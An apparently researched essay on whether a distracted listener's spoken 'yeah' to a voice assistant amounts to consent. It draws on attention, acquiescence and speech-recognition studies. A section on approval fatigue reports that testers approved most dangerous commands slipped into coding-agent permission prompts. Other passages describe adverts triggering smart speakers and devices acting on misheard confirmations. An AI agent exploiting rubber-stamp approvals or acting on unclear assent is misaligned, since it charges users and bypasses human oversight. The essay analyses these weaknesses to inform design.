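The intersection figure is hard to interpret on its own. A driver who retells a story badly while turning left may have understood it but had little attention to spare for speaking. The later recall test is better evidence because nobody was driving by then, so the drivers had either never taken in the missing content or forgotten it.

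People who were not driving still forgot about half of what they heard, so waiting until someone is free would prevent only part of the loss. The recall test came well after the stories, while the cook only has to remember the offer for a second or two before answering. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much the cook will have lost by the time they say "yeah". It is a better guide to what they will remember that evening, when they might still want to query the charge.

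Two earlier studies had found that driving did not impair the accuracy or comprehension of speech. Dell thought those findings made no sense, because speaking and understanding both demand attention, according to *Driven to distraction*, the University of Illinois' announcement of the research. But the earlier studies used simpler messages, so the results need not conflict. A driver may have enough attention left to follow a plain sentence but not a story in which each event depends on the last.

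If that is right, the length and structure of a spoken request matter as much as how busy the listener is. "Shall I turn the oven off?" contains one idea, about something the cook can see, and a busy person will probably understand it. The flight offer is shorter than one of the stories but contains a change of plan, a time, a price and a condition. To understand it, the cook also has to remember facts such as when the original flight was due to leave. A full list of fare terms would be harder to follow than anything the drivers heard.

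Some research seems to suggest that listening takes hardly any effort. In *Talking-associated cognitive loads degrade the quality of gaze behavior* (Suzuki, Suzuki and Uehara, 2025), 30 volunteers moved their eyes to targets on a screen as quickly and accurately as they could. While answering questions, they took an average of 1.23 seconds to settle their gaze after first reaching a target, compared with 0.55 seconds when they had nothing else to do. While listening to a recording of a novel, they took 0.49 seconds, which was not significantly different from the 0.55 seconds.

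Suzuki and colleagues told the volunteers to concentrate on the novel and understand it, but didn't test them on it. The researchers acknowledge that the volunteers may not have been paying much attention to the novel, which could explain why listening didn't interfere with their other task. The same doubt applies to any demonstration that a spoken message doesn't disturb people's driving or cooking, because they may have ignored the message.

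### How long a task occupies the mind

A person's attention takes time to return in full after they finish a task. In *Talking to your car can drive you to distraction*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2016) tested 257 drivers in ten 2015 car models as they used voice commands to place calls, dial numbers and tune the radio. Every few seconds a small red light flashed at the edge of their vision, and they pressed a switch when they saw it. They reacted more slowly during the voice tasks, and their reactions stayed measurably slower for up to 27 seconds afterward.

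Most of the recovery came early. The researchers divided the time after each task into three-second intervals and fitted a curve to the average reaction times:

reaction time in milliseconds = e^6.6915 × n^(−0.1878)

Here n is the interval number. The formula gives about 0.81 seconds for the first interval, 0.66 for the third and 0.53 for the ninth, so more than half of the improvement over the 27 seconds happens by the third interval. Five days of practice with the car made the voice tasks less demanding but did not remove the effect.

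Those car systems are now outdated. Drivers pressed a button on the steering wheel to start each command, and many of the systems were complicated and error-prone. Assistants built on language models are much easier to talk to, so one might expect them to be less demanding.

Large language models have so far not made in-car voice assistants less demanding than a phone call. *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini Live on public roads in Maryland. The study recruited 32 drivers and excluded six. A device on the driver's collarbone buzzed every few seconds, and the driver was supposed to press a switch each time. Drivers who were only following directions on a screen missed 29% of the buzzes. They missed about 44% while talking to Gemini Live, 43% on a hands-free call, and 52%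 while doing sums and memorizing words. Longer conversations with Gemini Live were no more demanding per minute than short ones.

Google paid for the study and employs two of its five authors. They emphasize that Gemini Live is no worse than a hands-free call, which large studies of everyday driving have not linked to more crashes. That comparison is relevant to road safety, but the comparison with ordinary driving is more relevant to consent. Drivers missed about 50% more signals when using Gemini Live than when only driving.

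The drivers did not seem to feel the difference between talking with Gemini Live and simply following directions. On a five-point scale for mental effort, the typical driver gave both the lowest possible rating. Monk and colleagues describe the ratings as broadly in line with their other measurements, and drivers did rate the sums and memorizing as hard work. But the ratings did not reflect the gap between conversation and plain driving. A cook who says "go on, I'm listening" may be sincere and still misjudge how much attention they have to spare.

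Talking with a car may sometimes help the driver. Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT on the Road*, tested 40 people in a moving simulator and found that they kept a steadier speed and lane position with a ChatGPT-based assistant than with a scripted one or none.

All three driving studies measured how well people drove or noticed other things while using an assistant, but none tested how well people understood what the assistant told them. *Driving Impairs Talking* is evidence that driving also interferes with understanding, but its participants talked to people, and it is 16 years old. A modern version would have a language-model assistant read drivers an offer with a price and a condition, then ask them what they had agreed to.

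The lingering effect that Strayer and colleagues found also needs a similar test outside the car. If it holds in kitchens, an assistant that repeats its offer as soon as the pan leaves the heat is still speaking to someone who is partly distracted by cooking. That would make it harder to choose when to ask, though a half-minute delay is a minor inconvenience in most cases.

### Older listeners

Being busy affects older people's listening too, but the two studies that compared age groups differ on whether it affects them more. Half the participants in *Driving Impairs Talking* were over 65, and the rest were in their late teens and early twenties. The older group remembered less to begin with, but driving reduced both groups' performance by about the same amount.

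Strayer and colleagues found that the gap between older and younger drivers widened during voice tasks. Drivers aged 54 to 70 took 18% longer than the youngest group to react to the light when they were only driving, and 30% longer during voice tasks. The gap in how many lights the two groups noticed grew from about 2% to 8.5%.

The studies measured different things, so both results could be right. Reacting to a light depends on speed, which divided attention may reduce more as people age. Either way, an older cook is likely to take in less of a spoken offer than a younger one doing the same job. Hearing loss, which becomes more common with age, adds to the problem regardless of attention. The Gemini Live study included no drivers over 60, so it does not help here.

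### Why long speech is harder than the same words in print

Listeners cannot look back as readers can, so they have to hold the earlier part of a spoken passage in working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep active at once, while making sense of the later part. Researchers who study cognitive load, the share of a person's limited mental capacity that current tasks take up, call this disadvantage of long or complex speech the transient information effect.

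For *Cognitive load theory, modality of presentation and the transient information effect* (2011), Leahy and Sweller taught primary-school pupils to read a temperature graph. All the pupils saw the graph, but some read the explanation and others heard it. When the explanation came in long passages, the pupils who read it learned more. When Leahy and Sweller repeated the experiment with shorter passages, the pupils who listened did better.

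The second result fits an older finding that pictures and speech work well together, because a pupil can keep looking at the graph while listening. Speech therefore becomes a worse way to explain things only when a passage contains more than the listener can hold in mind, which depends on the person and the material as well as on how long the passage lasts.

The pupils had nothing to do except learn. A cook is already using some working memory to track the pan, the next step in the recipe and whatever the child wants, so speech should become too much for the cook sooner. This follows from Leahy and Sweller's explanation, though they didn't test it.

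### Which part of the flight offer gets lost

The assistant gives the new time, the price and the refund rule, then asks "Shall I?" No experiment has tested this offer, but the research suggests how a distracted listener might miss each detail.

The time is the easiest of the three to understand, since the cook already knows about the trip and roughly when it starts. But it comes first, so the cook may miss it while still turning their attention from the child to the assistant. The cook also has to remember it the longest. A cook who missed or forgot it would probably realize they don't know when the flight leaves, and could ask.

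People expect a price, so anyone who hears an offer to change a flight is likely to listen for it, and a number followed by "euros" is distinctive. But a shout could cover the price, and the cook might assume the change is free.

The cook is most likely to miss the word "non-refundable". They are not waiting for it, and the question follows immediately, so they may already be preparing to answer. Monk and colleagues, reviewing earlier driving research, note that speaking interferes with other tasks more than listening does. Forgetting the word is a smaller risk than missing it, because it comes late and a cook who takes it in has to remember it for only a moment before saying "yeah".

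Missing only part of the word would be worse. If the fan or the child drowns out the first syllable of "nonrefundable", the cook hears "refundable" and believes the opposite of what was said, without noticing a gap that might make them suspicious.

The refund rule is also the detail a busy person is least likely to weigh. Deciding whether 85 euros is too much takes a moment, but to decide whether "non-refundable" matters, the cook has to imagine the trip falling through, estimate how likely that is, and perhaps remember the last time the child was ill. This takes the kind of thinking the cook is using on dinner. Busy people may also lean towards saying yes.

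A small loss on each detail makes a listener much less likely to catch them all. Suppose an undistracted listener has a 90% chance of catching each of the three details, and being busy reduces this by a fifth, the same proportion by which driving reduced recall of the stories, to 72%. If the chances are independent, the undistracted listener catches all three 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and the busy one 37% of the time. The 90% is invented, and the chances are not fully independent, because one shout can cover two neighbouring words. This would make the busy listener more likely than 37% to catch everything, but also more likely to miss both the price and the refund rule.

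## When a spoken yes is not agreement

The assistant can use only the cook's reply to judge how much of the offer the cook took in, and people say "yeah" for several reasons besides agreeing.

### What a short reply can do

"Yeah" can be an answer or only a backchannel, a sign that the person is listening, depending on what the assistant has just said. "Okay" can accept an invitation to dinner, but people also use it to close a topic they have heard enough about. "Yeah, yeah, in a minute" puts off the request. A listener in the room can usually tell these apart by tone and timing, but a written transcript loses most of that information.

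People seem to say small words such as "m" more often when they cannot see each other. *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) cites an analysis of recorded British conversations in which questioners followed an answer with such a word 36% of the time face to face and 50% of the time on the telephone. If people talk to a smart speaker as they talk on the phone, it will pick up many sounds that could be mistaken for a yes.

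Even a "yeah" that comes straight after a question may not answer it. *Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) discusses an exchange in which one speaker asks whether another has a car. The second speaker checks what she heard ("have a car?"), the first says "yeah", and the second answers "no". A program that took the first affirmative word after the question as the reply would record that the second speaker has a car.

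### Why a bare yes is weak evidence of understanding

Grounding is the process by which two speakers establish that one has understood the other. In Clark and Schaefer's account, they have grounded an utterance once both believe that the listener understood it well enough for current purposes. The speaker presents something, and the listener then gives evidence of having understood it. They rank that evidence roughly from weakest to strongest:

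1. The listener keeps paying attention.
2. The listener starts a relevant next turn, such as an answer.
3. The listener nods or says "uh huh" or "yeah".
4. The listener shows what they understood, for instance by paraphrasing it.
5. The listener repeats the speaker's words exactly.

A "yeah" to the flight offer both acknowledges and answers it, but an answer is good evidence of understanding mainly when it has some content. In one of Clark and Schaefer's recordings, a speaker asks who "evaluates" a property and is told that the surveyor does. The reply reveals a misunderstanding, and the speaker explains that the question was about who sets the selling price. "Yeah" would fit any yes-or-no question, including one the cook has imagined, so a misunderstanding can go unnoticed.

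Speakers ask for stronger evidence when the matter is complicated or a lot depends on it. When someone in the recordings gives a book's number as "F six two", the other person repeats it and waits for a "yes" before saying thank you. The flight offer includes a time and a price, so it is more like the book number than ordinary chat. A "yeah" is probably enough for "Shall I turn the oven off?", which fits Clark and Schaefer's assumption that speakers try to minimize their joint effort.

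Grounding establishes understanding, but it does not by itself produce permission, since the cook could repeat every detail of the offer and then refuse it. Without some grounding, though, there may be nothing to agree to. Clark and Brennan point out that "ask" can mean either uttering a question or getting the other person to recognize that you want an answer. If an assistant says "Shall I?" and the cook takes it for more chatter, the assistant has asked only in the first sense.

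### Whether busy people lean towards yes

People sometimes say yes to questions regardless of what is asked, a tendency psychologists call acquiescence or yea-saying. Knowles and Condon (1999), in *Why people say "Yes"*, timed people as they decided whether each of 100 adjectives described them. The list covered both ends of five personality traits, so someone who said yes to nearly everything contradicted themselves. The yea-sayers said yes faster than other people but took just as long to say no. In two further studies, people said yes more often when they answered under mental load.

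Knowles and Condon explain this with a theory that the psychologist Daniel Gilbert borrowed from Spinoza. On this theory, people accept an idea in the course of understanding it, and rejecting it is a second step that takes effort. A busy person may never reach it. Gilbert, Krull and Malone tested the theory in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (1990) by showing people true and false statements and interrupting them on some trials. Interruption made people more likely to take false statements for true, but no more likely to take true ones for false.

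The bias may depend on how likely a statement seems. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated one of Gilbert's experiments with both plausible and implausible statements. People mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, but the pattern flipped when they were implausible. This counts against the idea that people automatically accept whatever they understand. The cook could still be prone to the bias, though, because an offer to rebook a changed flight is plausible.

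*Uncovering the Role of Foreign Language on Acquiescence* (Hu, Suitner and Navarrete, 2024) reports three experiments in which 413 native Italian speakers did the adjective task, some of them in English, which should be harder. In two of the experiments, people working in English chose "It's me" more often than those working in Italian. There was no significant difference in the third, which was run online and did not exclude words people might not know. In all three, people took longer to choose "It's not me" than "It's me", and the gap was wider in English.

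People were only slightly more likely to say yes in English than in Italian. In the two experiments that found this difference, the odds of choosing "It's me" were about 15% lower in Italian. Someone who said yes to half the adjectives in English would have said yes to about 46% of them in Italian.

The people in these experiments were judging whether words like "talkative" described them, not giving permission. Saying yes committed them to nothing, and they had only two answers to choose from. A busy cook can also say "not now", and mental load may push some people towards that answer instead. The experiments make it plausible that distraction adds some unconsidered yeses, but they give no usable estimate of how many an assistant would collect.

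### The photocopier study

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports a well-known field experiment in which an experimenter approached 120 adults who were about to use a university photocopier and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") and others a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

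| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% agreed | 93% agreed | 94% agreed |
| Large | 24% agreed | 24% agreed | 42% agreed |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people followed a script for small favours, agreeing if the request came with something phrased like a reason. When the favour was large, people paid attention to the reason itself.

The famous part of this result comes from only 30 people, 15 in each of the first two small-favour groups, so the jump from 60% to 93% is the difference between nine people and fourteen. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports three further experiments at copying machines, with 82, 42 and 96 people. The two designed to compare their requests with the original ones did not reproduce the original result. In the first of these three experiments, people agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't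 want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they must have been listening to the reasons.

The photocopier study supports the drop in agreement for larger favours much better than the claim that people agree without thinking, so it would be unwise to rely on it as proof of that claim. The drop suggests that people are more careful when they notice what they would give up. That should protect the cook, provided they notice the price of the flight. A person at the copier could see the stack of paper and would have to stand and wait, but the cook can say "yeah" without effort and doesn't see the 85 euros leave the account.

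Newark and colleagues note that people often agree to help because refusing is uncomfortable. Most people probably find it easier to refuse a machine, so rates of agreement between strangers may overstate the problem with AI.

### Saying yes regardless of the question

Courts have dealt with a more serious version of the problem, called gratuitous concurrence, in which people tend to answer yes whether or not they agree with the question or even understand it. The Supreme Court of Queensland's *Equal Treatment Benchbook* (2026), a guide for judges, describes it among some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander witnesses. They may answer this way out of respect for the questioner, to avoid a confrontation, or because the question is confusing. In police interviews, a string of such answers can amount to a confession the person never meant to make.

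The guide illustrates this with *R v Kennedy*, a 1978 Northern Territory case in which a police officer tried to establish that a suspect knew he did not have to talk. Kennedy said yes when the officer asked if he understood this, and yes when the officer asked if he had to tell the story. He also said yes to both "am I making you tell me the story?" and "are you telling me because you want to?" Asking whether he understood was useless because it invited a yes, like the other questions, but this became obvious only when the officer asked opposite questions.

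A "no" can be just as unreliable. In *R v Watt*, a Queensland case, a complainant who spoke Wik Mungkan kept answering "no". Her interpreter told the judge that in her culture people say yes to someone on their side and no to someone against them, whatever the question.

The guide advises questioners to use short, plain sentences, hint at what they want to know and leave time for a reply. It warns against negative questions ("You didn't do that, did you?") and against offering two alternatives, because the witness may simply pick the second. It also warns that a witness who is not fluent may borrow the questioner's words without intending their standard English meaning. These are possibilities to check with each witness. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Witnesses* cautions that general jury directions about Indigenous witnesses encourage stereotyping, and that any direction should address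 the individual.

A cook at home is not facing a police officer, so we can't infer from these cases how often people humour a voice assistant. But the cases do show that a yes-or-no question can't reveal when someone is saying yes to everything. Asking "Did you get all that?" afterwards may only get another yes. In *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, Conrad, Davis and colleagues raise the same concern about survey researchers, whose follow-up questions can lead people to report problems they never had.

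### Approval by habit

People who have to approve similar requests all day may stop reading them. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, its older design asks users to approve commands one at a time.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported in August that users approve 97% of these prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93%.

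Neither number proves that people aren't looking, because most of the commands are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 commands are dangerous. A perfect reviewer who rejected only those would approve 99%, and someone who never read a prompt would approve 100%. Only their responses to the dangerous commands would distinguish them.

Anthropic hired 1,053 people for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

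The testers therefore approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. If they approved harmless ones 97% of the time, as ordinary users did, a yes was only about 1.1 times as likely for a harmless command as for a dangerous one (0.97 ÷ 0.864), so their approval was almost no evidence that a command was safe.

Real users may do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who is tired of clicking "approve" but goes back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. In addition, Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic check.

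Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. This could mean that people pay more attention when a question seems important. But a plan contains more to disagree with, and they may reject one just to ask for changes.

A kitchen assistant is unlikely to ask for permission dozens of times an hour, so the habit should form more slowly. It could still form over months of harmless questions about timers and shopping lists, and the assistant would then offer the flight in the same voice, with the same "Shall I?"

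### The quick yes that is real

One objection is that people often say yes quickly because they trust the assistant or don't mind what happens. A traveller whose assistant has handled a dozen flight changes well may be happy with any sensible flight under 100 euros, so following the details would waste their attention. Their "yeah" may sound the same as a distracted one, but it is real permission, as it is when someone hears the terms and does not care.

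There is some evidence that trust makes people more likely to say yes. In *Who's a yea-sayer?*, Posten and Steinmetz (2022) analysed survey answers from 76,523 people in 51 countries and found that people who trusted others more also tended to agree more across 144 questions on other subjects. The correlation was 0.25, so trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement. In a smaller study with a real choice, more trusting people were more likely to stay with the option already suggested to them. Posten and Steinmetz treat this as a bias that distorts questionnaires, but accepting a suggestion from someone you trust can also be a sensible way to decide.

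Many users of coding agents don't want to be asked for permission. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the permission prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Some of their quick approvals probably meant "get on with it".

A hurried yes can be real agreement when the person trusts the assistant to handle the details. But that agreement has limits, just as it does when someone says "just do it." It covers an ordinary flight change, but not an 85-euro charge if the assistant left out that the airline would have rebooked the traveller for free. And someone busy cooking who never realized the assistant had asked a question hasn't agreed, however much they trust it.

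A hurried yes is weak evidence that the person understood the specific terms. It is somewhat better evidence that they are content to let the assistant handle the matter, which may be enough when the terms are what they would expect.

### Signs that help to tell them apart

Timing settles a few cases. A "yeah" that comes before the assistant has mentioned the price can't show that the cook accepted it, although "yeah, whatever it costs" might. The length of the pause after the question is much less informative. Knowles and Condon's yea-sayers answered quickly, but so do people who have already made up their minds. *Response Latency Measurement in Surveys* uses response times to detect both strong attitudes and acquiescence, and describes them as a rather coarse way of looking into people's minds. A slow yes is no clearer, since the cook may have been weighing the price or listening to the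 end of the child's sentence.

Repeating a detail is better evidence than a plain yes. "Yeah, the 7:40's fine" shows that the cook heard the time and knows what the question was about, but not that they heard the price. Clark and Schaefer rank exact repetition as the strongest evidence of understanding, yet a person can echo a word without taking it in, as the Queensland guide warns about witnesses. "Non-refundable, okay" is weaker evidence than "so we lose the money if she's ill again", because the cook could say the second only after working out what the rule meant for them.

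A question such as "does my suitcase still go?" also shows that the cook is considering the offer, but it usually means they haven't accepted it yet. In Clark and Schaefer's recordings, people often clear up a detail before giving their answer, so an assistant should not treat a "yeah" just before the question as final.

A yes is also stronger evidence of agreement from someone who regularly turns down offers they don't want than from someone who has said yes forty times in a row. All forty offers may have been good, but the assistant can't tell from that record whether the person would have refused a bad one.

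People often give real permission without any of these signs, because they don't spell out what they think is obvious. A bare "yeah" is no reason to doubt that the cook wants the oven off, but in the flight example it doesn't show whether the person knows about the 85 euros.

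## When the system mishears the answer

Even a well-considered yes has to pass through a microphone and speech software before an agent can act on it. The system may make an error, called a misrecognition, about what somebody said, who said it, or whether they were talking to the device. A misrecognition can cause the system to miss a real yes, which the person then has to repeat, or to register permission that nobody gave.

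### How a permission can appear from nowhere

| Error | What happens in the kitchen |
|---|---|
| False activation | The child says "a lesson", and the speaker takes it for "Alexa" and listens for a command |
| Wrong words | The cook says "nah", and the transcript reads "yeah" |
| Backchannel taken as an answer | The cook says "mm-hm" on hearing that the flight has changed, and the software accepts the new one |
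| Speech meant for someone else | The cook says "yes, all right" to the child |
| Wrong speaker | The child, a guest or an actor on television says "yes" |
| Acting before a correction | The cook says "yeah, no, wait", and the payment goes out after "yeah" |
| Invented text | Nobody speaks, and the software transcribes the extractor fan as "okay" |

A false activation occurs when a device starts listening for a command although nobody addressed it. The flight offer can go wrong without one, because the microphone is already open after "Shall I?". But during a false activation, the people in the room don't know that the device is listening, so they have no reason to correct it.

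People catch many other errors straight away. In a letter to two US senators, Amazon (2018) gave the example of a busy kitchen where Alexa sets a timer for 13 minutes instead of 30. The customer normally notices from Alexa's response and repeats the request. That is good enough for a timer, which costs nothing to change. But if the assistant mishears "nah" as "yeah", the cook may first learn of it from "Done, you're on the 7:40", after the assistant has already spent the 85 euros.

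### The Portland recording

In May 2018 an Oregon woman from the Portland area who gave only her first name, Danielle, told a local television station that her family's Amazon Echo had recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of her husband's employees in Seattle. The employee phoned and told them to unplug their devices. WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple’s conversation* reports that the couple had been talking about hardwood floors.

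*Amazon Explains Why Woman’s Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded and Shared Her Conversation* (Pullen, 2018) printed Amazon's full explanation, which had four steps.

1. A word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa", and the Echo woke up.
2. The software interpreted the talk that followed as a request to send a message.
3. Alexa asked aloud, "To whom?", and matched more of the talk to a name in the customer's contact list.
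4. Alexa asked aloud whether that name was right, and interpreted more of the talk as "right".

Amazon's servers normally re-examine the wake word with more powerful software before they process anything else, so that check probably failed too, which would make five mistakes.

Amazon told the senators that Alexa confirms important actions with the customer, and that this makes such events "exceedingly rare". In Portland the device did ask for confirmation, but this failed because it relied on the same speech recognition as the earlier steps.

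All the checks drew on the same conversation. When a device asks an unexpected question, the people nearby usually say nothing or say "what?", and the request lapses. This couple were already talking to each other, so each question was followed by speech that the software could mistake for an answer. The early mistakes probably made the later ones more likely. Once the software had registered a request to send a message, it tried to match what it heard next to a name in the contact list, and after that to a yes.

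The couple also did not know that the device was listening, so they could not object. Alexa misheard what they said, and its questions could protect them only if they noticed a voice they weren't attending to. People following one conversation often miss another, and the couple seem not to have heard the questions.

This kind of failure is rare, though it is hard to tell how rare. Amazon knew of fewer than ten complaints about Alexa mistaking a conversation for a request to send a message, when customers were talking to Alexa billions of times a month. But Danielle found out only because the recipient phoned. If he had deleted the recording without telling her, she would not have known to complain. In 2017, a North Carolina man said his Echo had sent 20 seconds of his conversation to his insurance agent, according to WHYY.

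### How often devices wake by mistake

In the best-known study of false activation, *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of Netflix shows to popular smart speakers, twice in Boston and twice in London. They filmed the devices' lights and monitored their network traffic to see when the speakers woke up, and discarded cases where an actor had said the wake word.

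The study's most quoted figure, 0.95 false activations an hour, is only for the Google Home Mini during *The West Wing*. Across all the shows, the worst devices averaged 0.40 an hour. Most activations were short, but a tenth of those on Apple's HomePod lasted at least 10 seconds, longer than the whole flight offer.

Some wake words are triggered by mistake far more often than others. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) played thirteen 24-hour samples of English television, news and recorded speech to 11 smart speakers in a soundproof room. They found 197 false triggers for Microsoft's "Cortana", 99 for "Alexa", 16 for Google's wake words and 8 for "Hey Siri". "A lesson" triggered Alexa, and "OK, cool" triggered Google's assistant. Six hours of environmental noise without speech or music triggered none of the speakers.

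Schönherr and colleagues also tested the second check, in which the manufacturer's servers analyze the audio for the wake word again. It accepted about half of the sounds that had falsely triggered the devices, although Microsoft's servers accepted only 8 of Cortana's 197. A second check on the same sound can therefore be very good, but it often makes the same mistake as the first.

Both studies are old, and manufacturers have updated their detectors since, but the problem remains. *Beyond Activation* (2026) describes the trade-off designers still face, in which a stricter detector wakes by mistake less often but misses more real commands. Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million to settle a lawsuit over recordings that began when its assistant misheard a wake word, and Apple had reached a similar $95 million settlement, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant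 Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). Google denied wrongdoing, and its settlement still needed a judge's approval at the time.

The most detailed recent figures are from Samsung. In *Not All Speech Is Intent*, Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026) note that a false activation can produce a clean, sensible transcript, for instance from a line of television dialogue, so the words alone do not reveal the mistake. They built a check that runs after transcription and uses the sound, the device's situation and the recent history along with the words. They tested it on 3,667 activations of a commercial assistant, 1,309 of them unintended.

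The basic check is a language model that estimates the probability that an activation was unintended and blocks the activation if that probability exceeds a chosen threshold. An improved version infers that it made a mistake when a user says something like "stop" or "I didn't ask you", and records the circumstances.

| Version and threshold | False activations blocked | Real requests blocked, clean audio | Real requests blocked, problem audio |
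|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, 0.85 | 55% | 6% | 21% |
| Basic, 0.90 | 25% | 3% | 11% |
| With memory, 0.85 | 43% | 2% | 7% |
| With memory, 0.90 | 41% | 2% | 7% |

"Problem audio" covers noise, other voices, unclear pronunciation and clipped recordings, so most kitchens would produce it. The version with memory rejects fewer real requests, though this test included some of the recordings it had learned from. In every row, nearly half or more of the false activations still get through. Learning from complaints also comes too late for a non-refundable purchase, because the user says "I didn't ask you" after the assistant has acted.

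### Who was speaking, and to whom

After "Shall I?", the assistant has to separate the cook's answer from everything else in the room. Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *DuplexAct*, tested 14 full-duplex models on this and other conversational skills, using real and synthetic recordings. The median model correctly stayed silent 75% of the time when it heard background talk or remarks to somebody else, and 94% of the time when it only had to wait for the user to finish. Scores for ignoring speech not meant for the models ranged from 12% to 99%, and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 scored 93.5%.

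A model can stay silent and still use what it heard. Dong and colleagues also checked whether its next reply left out the irrelevant speech. GPT-Realtime-2.1 passed this test in 74% of the cases where it had stayed silent, so it both stayed silent and left the speech out about 69% of the time (0.935 × 0.738). In the kitchen, the assistant might say nothing when the child announces that mornings are best, and then look for a morning flight.

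When a user's short reply, or backchannel, gave the models no reason to stop, they kept speaking in 85% to 91% of cases on average. But when the reply showed that the user wanted a shorter or simpler explanation, the models that kept talking adapted what they were saying only about 5% of the time. The benchmark did not test whether a model would treat "mm-hm" as approval for a purchase.

Sometimes the device hears a real command from someone who shouldn't be giving it. WHYY's report describes a six-year-old who asked Alexa for a dollhouse and got a $170 one, and a Burger King advert that triggered Google Home devices by asking about the Whopper. In 2016, an example command in a radio item about the Echo reset a listener's thermostat.

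Amazon stores acoustic fingerprints of adverts so that its devices can recognize and ignore them. The Echo that Schönherr and colleagues took apart held 50 fingerprints, mostly of adverts for Amazon products, and Amazon's servers checked against a larger set. This works for a recording that plays in many homes, but not for live speech from a guest or a child.

For those, a system needs to recognize voices. Speaker identification picks the most likely match among known voices, while speaker verification tests whether a voice belongs to a particular person. Smart speakers have offered voice profiles for years, but Schönherr and colleagues explain that these were meant for personalizing results, not for security, since a similar voice or a recording could fool them.

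Xu and colleagues stress that even perfect voice recognition would not establish authorization. After recognizing the speaker, the system must still determine whether the traveller's partner may change the traveller's flight, or whether the cook's "yes" was for the child.

Eye contact would help a system tell when someone is speaking to it, since people tend to look at whoever they are addressing. But *Beyond Activation* describes an earlier comparison in which wake words produced more successful interactions than gaze did, partly because people looked away. Gaze control would work poorly for a cook who is watching a pan.

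### Wrong words and invented words

Speech recognition makes more mistakes with some people than with others. The standard measurement comes from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), which ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. Recognition has improved a lot since then, but Xu and colleagues note that error rates still depend heavily on accent and noise, and that a good average can hide large differences between groups.

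Those figures are for whole conversations, so they don't measure how often a system mistakes "nah" for "yeah". Both words are common, which helps, but a one-word answer has no surrounding sentence that the software can use to check it.

People whose speech is harder for software to process may suffer from both kinds of error. Samsung's basic check, at its stricter setting, blocked 21% of real requests with problem audio, compared with 6% of clean ones. Someone with an unfamiliar accent may therefore have to repeat a real yes more often, though Samsung's published results do not separate accent from noise. Dubois and colleagues found that unclear speech also caused more false activations. Relative to the amount of dialogue, *Narcos* caused the most, mainly through Spanish lines and poorly pronounced English.

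Recognition software can also turn an unclear sound into a sensible phrase that nobody said. Saraswat and colleagues call this rounding to the nearest valid phrase, and look for it by comparing two models' transcripts. If the two disagree, the original transcript is suspect. An assistant waiting for a yes or a no could use the same method before spending money.

In the extreme case, the system transcribes words that nobody said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's Whisper transcription model, as of 2023, invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of the recordings they tested. This happened more often when speech contained longer stretches without words, which are common in people with aphasia, a language disorder. A pause after an assistant asks "Shall I?" might cause the same error, but the study didn't test short answers to an assistant.

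Full-duplex models have a related fault. They sometimes start talking when nobody has spoken to them. Nishi (2026), in *Causal Analysis and Mitigation of Spurious Onsets in Full-Duplex Speech LLMs*, let two openly available models answer a request and then gave them five minutes of complete silence. Moshi started talking again in 30% of the 40 trials and PersonaPlex in 27.5%. This is different from inventing a user's answer, but a model that starts talking unprompted might also start an action unprompted.

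Nishi's remedy reruns the model from just before the user's last request, with that request muted. If the model says much the same thing anyway, the software suppresses the speech. At the middle setting, this caught every false start in the tests and let nearly all real responses through. A developer could try the same test on a payment by checking whether the model would have made it if the cook had said nothing. Nishi applied the test only to speech, and it would not catch a "yes" from the child, because the model would be responding to a real sound.

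### How much a heard yes is worth

The chance that a heard yes is real depends on the system's error rates and on how many people meant yes in the first place. Suppose a system detects 97% of real yeses, and wrongly reports a yes 5% of the time when the person meant something else or said nothing. If p is the share of people who mean yes, then Bayes' rule gives:

chance that a heard yes is real = 0.97p ÷ (0.97p + 0.05(1 − p))

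Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 offers and 700 people want to accept. It detects 679 of those acceptances and wrongly reports 15 more from the other 300 people, so 98% of the yeses it detects are real. If only 100 of the 1,000 mean yes, as might happen when many of the conversations began with a false activation, it detects 97 real yeses and 45 false ones, so only 68% are real. The system's error rates are the same in both cases, but a detected yes is much less reliable in the second because fewer people meant yes.

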